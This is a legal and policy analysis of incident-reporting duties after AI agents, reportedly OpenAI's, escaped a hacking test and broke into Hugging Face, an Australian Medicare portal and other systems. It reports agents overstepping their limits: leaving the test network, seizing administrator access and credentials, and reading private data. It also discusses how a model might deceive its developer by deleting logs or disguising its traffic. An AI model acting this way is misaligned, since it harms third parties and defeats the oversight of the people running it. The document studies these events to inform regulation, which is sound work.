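OpenAI and Hugging Face date the intrusion differently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical timeline from Hugging Face that runs from 9 to 13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. Both can be right, because Hugging Face includes the preparations, when the agents were taking over a computer elsewhere to use as a base, while OpenAI counts from early on Saturday 11 July, when the agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's own servers.

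The rest of the dates are clearer:

- On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected an intrusion "earlier this week". It blamed an autonomous AI agent system but didn't know which model was behind it. The company had already told law enforcement.
- On Friday 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
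- On Sunday 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation.
- On Monday 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

Cameron's *The five-day gap* counts five days, from the 16th to the 21st, in which Hugging Face believed it was facing a criminal attack. The true gap probably ran from the 13th, when the agents took their last recorded action, to the 20th, when OpenAI told Hugging Face, a day before it told the public. During that week Hugging Face had to assume that the intruder might sell what it had taken. OpenAI's logs would have shown that the agents wanted material about a test, and where they had put the files.

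Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and when it got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The public disclosure on 16 July made it much easier to match the evidence, because OpenAI then knew about the breach.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed the agents' logs at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings.

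### CIRCIA's deadline on those dates

If CIRCIA's rule had been in force as CISA proposed it, OpenAI would very probably have been a covered entity because of its size. Hugging Face might have been too small to be covered unless it met one of the criteria for technology companies.

| Company and date | What it knew | Would the 72 hours start? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Scanning inside its research network, which staff traced to a test | Probably not | None |
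| OpenAI, 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of an internal service | Arguably | 8 July |
| Hugging Face, probably 13 July | An intruder in its production systems, with some of its credentials | Yes, if CIRCIA covered it | 16 July |
| OpenAI, 19 or 20 July | Administrator-level compromise of part of its cloud systems | Probably | 22 or 23 July |
| OpenAI, 20 July | Evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | No | None |

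On 27 June the staff had an explanation for the activity that seemed harmless. They were right about its source but misjudged how serious it was. A company that mistakes an incident for a test running as planned doesn't have the reasonable belief that starts CIRCIA's reporting period.

The 5 July alert is a closer case. Staff had proof that an intruder controlled the service, but CISA might not have called the damage substantial, since the service supplied software to research machines and OpenAI took it offline the same day. If the damage did count as substantial, the report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. The report probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI knew where the agents would go next. Although CIRCIA doesn't require it, OpenAI told the service's developer about the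 flaw on 6 July so that the developer could fix it for other users.

By the third alert, OpenAI was also a victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that its agents had administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If a criminal gang had gained the same access, OpenAI would have had little doubt that it had to report the incident.

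OpenAI might still have argued that CISA's exclusion for good-faith testing applied, but the argument seems weak. The exclusion covers incidents that someone causes while doing what the system's owner asked. OpenAI owned these systems, but it had asked the agents to attack practice targets, not its cloud accounts. However, CISA's proposal doesn't say how far an AI agent can stray from its task before the exclusion stops applying.

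The last row of the table is the most important. On 20 July OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and CIRCIA would not have required it to report that break-in. OpenAI's report about its own servers would have had to identify whoever was responsible, as far as OpenAI knew, so CISA might have learned about Hugging Face indirectly. A developer whose agents didn't damage its own systems wouldn't have to send even that report.

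Hugging Face could probably have written a good report by its deadline of 16 July. It used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would normally have expected the work to take days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A victim without that option might have spent much of its 72 hours reading logs by hand.

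### Whether personal data was involved

The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. They also read technical records tied to searches on its dataset server. None of this looks like the "private information" that triggers a victim notice in New York. The agents also used Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed on the internet.

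The GDPR is broader. Hugging Face has European users, and if the search records contained usernames or network addresses, they were probably personal data. The 72-hour duty would then have applied, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception seems likely to apply to a few search records. It would be harder to justify if the agents read messages between employees, whose personal data the GDPR also protects. OpenAI's technical report lists Hugging Face's internal messaging platform among the services its agents accessed.

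It isn't certain when those 72 hours would have started. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the breach had affected customer data, so it could argue that it wasn't yet aware of a personal data breach. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) records that the company told data protection agencies as well as the police about a breach in 2024, when it suspected that someone had accessed its users' authentication secrets. The July 2026 announcement mentions only law enforcement.

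OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. For the data Hugging Face controlled, the GDPR duty to notify would fall on Hugging Face, not on the intruder.

### The intrusion at the Medicare portal

The Australian intrusion was much smaller, but the delay was longer. In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the intrusion after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on these messages.

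An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics.

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | The agent enters the portal |
| By Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
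| Thursday 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| Friday 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's security team begins to assess the email |
| Monday 14 September | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real |
| Tuesday 15 September | The team confirms the flaw |
| About Saturday 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the intrusion |

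Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States when it happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also gave that date.

The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about it. It found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days before Services Australia did. The news took another nine days to move through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

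### Delays inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability", which was accurate, but an agency that receives many reports of flaws may not expect one to be about a flaw that somebody has already used to get in. Although its security team checks the inbox daily, nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed.

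Checking the report was reasonable. OpenAI offered supporting evidence and a briefing, but anyone can send an email in OpenAI's name, and Services Australia needed to know that the flaw existed. It's harder to see why the news took several more days to reach the officials who coordinate Australia's response to cyber attacks. The messages show that some government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

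If Services Australia had been under a 72-hour deadline to tell the national coordinator, the trigger would have made a difference of several days:

- Counting from the email's arrival, the report would have been due early on Sunday 13 September, before anyone had started to check the flaw.
- Counting from when the team began to assess the email, it would have been due on Monday 14 September.
- Counting from confirmation, it would have been due on Friday 18 September.

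The coordinator heard about the intrusion after all three dates, so a deadline might have helped a little, even with the latest trigger. But it could have affected only the last nine days, because the agency couldn't report an intrusion it hadn't detected.

### What the agent reached

In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The agent retrieved some non-public data, so this was a breach of confidentiality, but OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached patients' records, other personal information or login details.

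The assurance came from the company that had caused the intrusion, so it was not an independent source. But OpenAI had the agent's record of what it did, while a victim usually has to infer what happened from traces on its own machines. Services Australia could check the account against its own logs, if it had kept them since June. An earlier email would have made that check easier.

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian targets. OpenAI's agents breached at least four government websites, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026). The premier of New South Wales said one agent had accessed a research database belonging to the state's crime statistics bureau.

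### Which Australian law applied to OpenAI

On the facts published so far, probably none of Australia's reporting duties applied to OpenAI.

The Privacy Act requires whoever holds the personal information to assess and report a data breach. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia would have had to notify the patients, even though OpenAI would have known about the theft first. The agent apparently reached no personal information, so there was nothing to notify patients about.

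The 12-hour and 72-hour reporting limits for critical infrastructure apply to the organisations responsible for it, and OpenAI wasn't responsible for the Medicare portal. The Cyber Security Act's 72-hour limit is for reporting ransom payments, and nobody demanded a ransom.

Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, advises organisations that suspect an AI provider of compromising their security to notify the provider immediately and ask for more information. It also suggests using contracts to get information or a security audit. This is sensible advice for a victim like Hugging Face, which had discovered the intrusion and already had OpenAI as a customer. It could not help Services Australia in July because the agency did not suspect anything.

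The Australian government has since said it is considering changes to the law, which may include requiring AI companies to report breaches their products cause.

### Duties that fall only on the victim

Breach laws require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, because it's normally the only party that can be expected to comply. A ransomware gang won't report its own attack to CISA. The victim has damaged systems, a legal address and a regulator.

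An AI developer has an address and a regulator too, and it has the agent's logs, which may show every system the agent entered, including some whose owners never noticed. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI said on 28 July that it was notifying the services' owners directly. The agents had only read data in two of the accounts, and an account's owner could easily miss that kind of access.

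The closest existing model in breach law is the GDPR's rule that a supplier processing data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach. But OpenAI wasn't processing data for Hugging Face or Services Australia, so the rule wouldn't cover it any more than it would cover another intruder.

Under US environmental law, by contrast, the person in charge of a ship or plant that spills oil into navigable waters must tell the federal government immediately. The people downstream may not know about the spill, and the operator is better placed to say what leaked and how much. An AI agent that escapes from a test resembles a spill in those respects, though it can cause damage thousands of miles away and may leave no visible trace.

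*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for better information-sharing requirements. It also considers the newer state laws on AI developers, and the version published by LawAI concludes that it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any mandatory disclosure. A California official later said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under that state's law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

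This gap may matter despite the common reply that a company whose agent breaks into someone else's computer already has plenty of other laws to worry about. Criminal law, consumer protection law and negligence law could each make the company pay for the damage, but it is less clear that they would make it tell the victim in time.

### Computer-crime law

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, considers that the actions OpenAI described its agents taking would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if a person had carried them out. Alston & Bird notes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. Both firms find the case harder when the actor is an AI agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) takes the same view.

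The CFAA is difficult to apply here because its main offences require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or intentionally caused damage. On the public evidence, OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to stay inside the test environment. They may have been careless about whether the agents would, but that does not mean they intended them to get out.

Schneier, a security researcher, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the act. He compares the intrusion with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released as an experiment and that disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted Morris even though he hadn't meant to do damage. The comparison has some force, since both were experiments that went further than planned. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that this was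 enough to convict him. Prosecutors would have to show something similar about OpenAI.

Schneier also says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He may well be right about the politics, but proving intent would pose the same problem.

Australian law has a similar limit. Sparke Helmore points to two offences in the Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised changes to data. For both, prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or the change, which could be difficult if an AI model acted by itself. The evidence may also be overseas. The Australian government has set up an inquiry that will examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

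Mishcon de Reya suggests that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may have a gap, because it's unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious cyber harm is, or should be, an offence. Closing that gap would give developers a stronger reason to contain their agents, but it wouldn't require them to warn anyone when containment failed.

None of these offences includes a duty to report. Criminal law might even discourage reporting, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible. Prosecutors can reward companies that come forward, and lawyers often advise clients to do so when they expect the facts to come out anyway. Lawyers are less likely to give that advice when only the company's own logs show what happened.

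### Consumer-protection law

State attorneys general have moved faster than criminal prosecutors. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company may have broken the law (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They mentioned consumer protection and data privacy but did not name a particular statute. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop tests of this kind until it can show that it can run them safely.

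Alabama followed with a subpoena, which Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* dates to 20 August. California's attorney general announced his own investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Laws of this kind mainly protect customers from misleading or unfair business practices. Hugging Face wasn't misled into buying anything, so the state may need to show that OpenAI deceived someone else, perhaps through what it told the public about its safety measures. That argument is possible but indirect, and it would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing about its testing.

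The subpoena, though, is a far stronger way to get information than any breach report. It makes 16 requests. OpenAI must identify every network, account and computer system involved, hand over everything about how it discovered the intrusion, and produce documents that show the harm to anyone affected. A victim would report some of the same facts on CIRCIA's form, but not employees' complaints about the safety of model testing, which Alabama also requests.

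One request in Alabama's subpoena covers documents about "any other incidents" in which an OpenAI model got into a computer system without authorisation. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, eight days before the date of the subpoena, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. Read literally, the request covered the Medicare records when the Australian government didn't yet know about them. Alabama had a legal power to demand those records, while the agency that the agent had broken into had no right to be told about them. We found no public record of what OpenAI has given Alabama, or when.

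Subpoenas can reveal a great deal about an intrusion that is already public, but they're a poor way to discover one. The attorneys general wrote 13 days after OpenAI's public statement, and Alabama issued its subpoena 17 days after that. The subpoena defines the intrusion by referring to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report. If neither company had published anything, Alabama would have had little reason to issue it.

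### Negligence and privacy claims

Negligence comes closer to filling the gap because it doesn't require intent. A victim would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it a loss. The two alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion would help such a claim. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Many American courts also recognise a duty to warn people whom one's own conduct has endangered. A court might apply this duty to a developer that knows its agent has broken into a particular company and says nothing. This would be the closest thing in existing law to a duty to report, but it sets no fixed deadline, and a developer would learn whether it had waited too long only after a lawsuit.

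The likely damages may also be too small for the threat of a lawsuit to give a developer much reason to hurry. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss between parties that have no contract covering it. Services Australia would have trouble showing much loss.

Victims may not want to sue either. In OpenAI's public statement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence. Working together probably served Hugging Face better than suing would have, but it means a court may never decide what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

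Individuals in Australia can now sue over a serious invasion of privacy, which would cover some misuse of personal information. Sparke Helmore doubts that this would be easy to do against an AI company, since the person would need evidence of what the company did and that it was reckless. The person would also need to know that an agent had read their records.

### When OpenAI chose to tell

OpenAI had no clear duty to report, so the timing was up to the company. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later, faster than any of the 72-hour laws would have required. It then published updates, a technical report of more than 30 pages and, through METR and Redwood Research, an outside review. It was slower in the Medicare case, taking at least 29 days to send one email.

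Some of the difference has fair explanations. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious and had ended only a week earlier, while the Medicare intrusion was minor and almost two months old when OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI was also reviewing an enormous number of runs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and by one count that Dempsey cites, the leading developers have had tens of thousands of incidents. Somebody has to sort through these, and most must be far less serious than a break-in at a government agency.

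But the victims were also in different positions. Hugging Face had announced its breach, called in the FBI and found one of OpenAI's server names in its evidence, so it might well have identified OpenAI without being told. Services Australia wasn't looking for anything, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to find out. OpenAI was quick to tell Hugging Face and slow to tell Services Australia, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

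White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and described new safety measures. OpenAI has also said that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is made in hindsight, but if it's roughly right, a developer could sometimes warn a target before the damage is done, which no reporting duty on the victim can achieve.

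Such monitoring might have caught the intrusion into the Medicare portal in June. Without it, a law could only have shortened the delay after OpenAI found out. A 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's own record of 12 August, would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

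## Reporting deadlines for AI developers and software makers

A few new laws require AI developers to report incidents involving their own models, whoever the victim is. California's is in force, New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws mostly cover catastrophes, so a break-in that injures nobody tends to fall below their threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

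### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. So far these are mostly the largest AI companies. A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

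California's frontier AI statute requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trains a frontier model therefore has to report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. Law firms describe the duty differently. ZwillGen says it applies to all frontier developers, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a duty for large ones.

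The act doesn't define "discovering". A developer might learn on 1 March that its agent was inside another company's network, but not realise until 14 March that the episode meets the legal definition. Its report would be due on 16 March if the deadline runs from the first date, or on 29 March if it runs from the second.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it copies much of the wording of California's law. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singles out the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from that law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted the 72 hours from when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. We found no sign that the 2026 amendment changed this. An encyclopedia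 article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Reports in New York will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what they must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four items, and neither list includes the victim's name. A developer could fill in either form in an afternoon, so 15 days seems generous.

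Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find an incident that the developer never reported. We found no reliable figure for the Illinois reporting deadline, so the comparison below omits the state.

All these laws focus on the biggest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting that also covers smaller models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that changes its strategy as it spreads. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller general-purpose models but doesn't require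 it.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing how well its newest model can hack. The AI agent leaves the test network, breaks into a payroll company's servers and copies some source code. The break-in injures nobody, and the payroll company spends $2 million to clean up. California defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and New York's final definition closely follows them.

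| Clause in SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or modification, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No. The weights stayed where they were, and there was no injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not. The damage is too small |
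| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. The developer lost control, but there was no injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Possibly. It depends on how the agent got out |

The clause on catastrophic risk comes close to applying. SB 53 defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from its developer's control, and the agent did both. A lawyer for the payroll company might argue that the risk materialised when the attack happened, and that any resulting harm counts. This reading seems weak, because the definition refers to the risk of a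 billion-dollar loss, which didn't occur. But property includes intangible property, so an agent that stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency would meet the clause without injuring anyone.

The deception clause is where lawyers have most to argue about, because it requires no injury and no minimum loss. It does have three other conditions:

- The model must have deceived the developer. Exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive if the agent's logs show it openly. Deleting those logs, or disguising its traffic as routine updates, probably would be.
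- It must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The developer could say that the whole episode was part of a hacking test. The better answer is that the test was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not deception of the people running it.
- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer would point to the modest damage. A regulator could reply that a model able to escape and hack a company unaided might do far worse next time.

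The payroll break-in is probably not reportable, unless the logs show deception. California's official position was that the Hugging Face breach also fell below the reporting threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have caught such cases more easily. It had a 72-hour reporting deadline and counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks the state should have kept the earlier bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

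New York's act originally had a similar list, which included the "escape of model weights" and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. An agent that gets out of its test network is a good example of such a failure. In 2026 New York adopted California's definition, which made the two laws' definitions consistent but probably removed the clause that best fitted that summer's attacks.

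OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Agencies can clarify a definition, but removing its requirement of death or injury would probably take a new act.

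### The EU's rules for AI developers

The EU's AI Act has two separate sets of reporting duties.

One EU reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must report a "serious incident" to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most of them, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

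A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results. Applied to the payroll break-in:

- There is no death or serious harm to anyone's health.
- A payroll company's servers are unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the company can restore them, so the disruption isn't irreversible.
- A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights is arguable if the agent read employees' personal data, because data protection is such a right. It is a poor fit if the agent copied only source code.
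- Serious harm to property or the environment is also arguable, since $2 million is a lot of money to some companies.

Even if one of these applied, this duty wouldn't cover an experimental hacking agent, because the act doesn't list such agents as high-risk systems.

The duty that matters more for OpenAI or Anthropic applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, these providers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

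The act gives no number of days for these models. A voluntary code of practice does, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise an initial report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another machine;
- 10 days for a death;
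- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The days count from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The five-day category is the only one in these laws and codes that plainly describes an AI agent hacking a company. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so the code would have called for a report by 25 July. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. The brief adds that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of such incidents or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

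Lawyers could still disagree about three things. The code doesn't give a figure in euros for "serious", so a brief intrusion might not qualify. The AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that it only has to report the four results listed in the act.

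The table compares the laws for the payroll break-in.

| Law | First report due | Recipient | Is the break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours from learning of it | Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | 15 days from awareness, sometimes less | National authority | No |
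| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay (5 days under the code) | AI Office | Probably, if the developer signed the code |

### Software flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines for companies that make software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had 24 hours to send an early warning. The warning goes through a single online platform to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or another way to reduce the risk becomes available. The rest of the act, which sets security standards for products, applies from December 2027.

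This differs from reporting a breach, because the manufacturer may not have suffered one. For example, when intruders exploited a flaw in a VPN device that Intercontinental Exchange used, the company had to report the intrusion to the SEC. If this happened now with a device sold in Europe, the device's manufacturer would have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning of the attack, even if its own network was untouched. Unlike Intercontinental's report, the manufacturer's would concern every customer with that device.

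The manufacturer doesn't have to assess how much damage the attack did, so most arguments about materiality don't arise. It must tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If it's slow, the response teams can tell users themselves. None of the AI laws described here has an equivalent.

The act covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting. Its definition requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A criminal who uses AI fits this definition. It's less clear whether an agent that escapes from a test does, since its developer meant no harm and perhaps the agent didn't either. A manufacturer might argue that it has nothing to report, and the word "malicious" gives that argument some support. We think a regulator would probably reject it, because other users are in the same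 danger whatever the agent's motives.

An AI developer can be a manufacturer too. If it sells a coding agent that customers install on their own machines, it must report exploited flaws in that program. A model that customers reach only through a website is mostly outside the act. If a developer's agent exploits a flaw in someone else's product, the maker of that product must report it within 24 hours of finding out.

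### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted them all, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, among other things. Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering such reporting.

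Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further, telling reporters that new standards would require frontier AI companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also describes breach reporting as a requirement. But according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed rapid notification among six obligations that the government "would consider".

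| Status | Measure |
|---|---|
| Promised | A law on frontier AI, due to reach Parliament in 2027 |
| Promised | A regulator that can impose significant penalties |
| Promised by the prime minister, but "consider" in the review | Mandatory reporting of incidents to the government |
| To be considered | A fixed time limit for reports |
| To be considered | Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses |
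| To be considered | Criminal penalties for egregious violations, and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's AI model |

The government hasn't said how many hours developers would have to report an incident, what would start the deadline, or how serious an incident must be. Albanese didn't directly answer a question about whether the Medicare incident would have broken the planned law. Under the proposals, developers would notify the government. The government was the victim in the Medicare case, so one message could have both met the reporting requirement and informed the victim. If an agent broke into a private hospital, the hospital would have to rely on officials to tell it.

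Developers may not strongly resist mandatory reporting. When OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to the parliamentary inquiry in October, he said that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry's early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. This would partly solve a problem with all the laws above, which depend on companies to report themselves, but it might be hard to arrange for companies with headquarters in California.

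Other governments are at an earlier stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in UK regulation.

In the United States, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The announcement came just after a case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy didn't load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The task force has since asked a senior defence official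 to design a process for such reports. We found no statute that requires these disclosures, though *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress could pass one.

### Whether to tell the injured party

None of the AI laws above requires the developer to tell the organisation that its agent broke into. The official who receives the report might not tell that organisation either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share a report with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include the payroll company or a foreign government. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion and counted from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented it, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August. That was two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, and SB 53 wouldn't have required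 it to send that email any sooner.

The argument for telling the victim directly is that the victim can do the most with the information. It can replace passwords, close the security hole and check its logs before it deletes them. Sending one message takes the developer little time compared with a week of investigation, and the message would also start the victim's own reporting deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR's rule for suppliers already require this kind of notice when a product or contract connects a company to the people at risk.

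A developer may not know whom to notify, because it may have only a server's network address. If it reports every odd request by every agent, recipients will start to ignore the messages. The visa applications, for example, were unwanted but weren't a break-in. A company might also fear that its message will be used against it in a lawsuit. And a message can go astray, as the email to Services Australia did for almost 36 hours.

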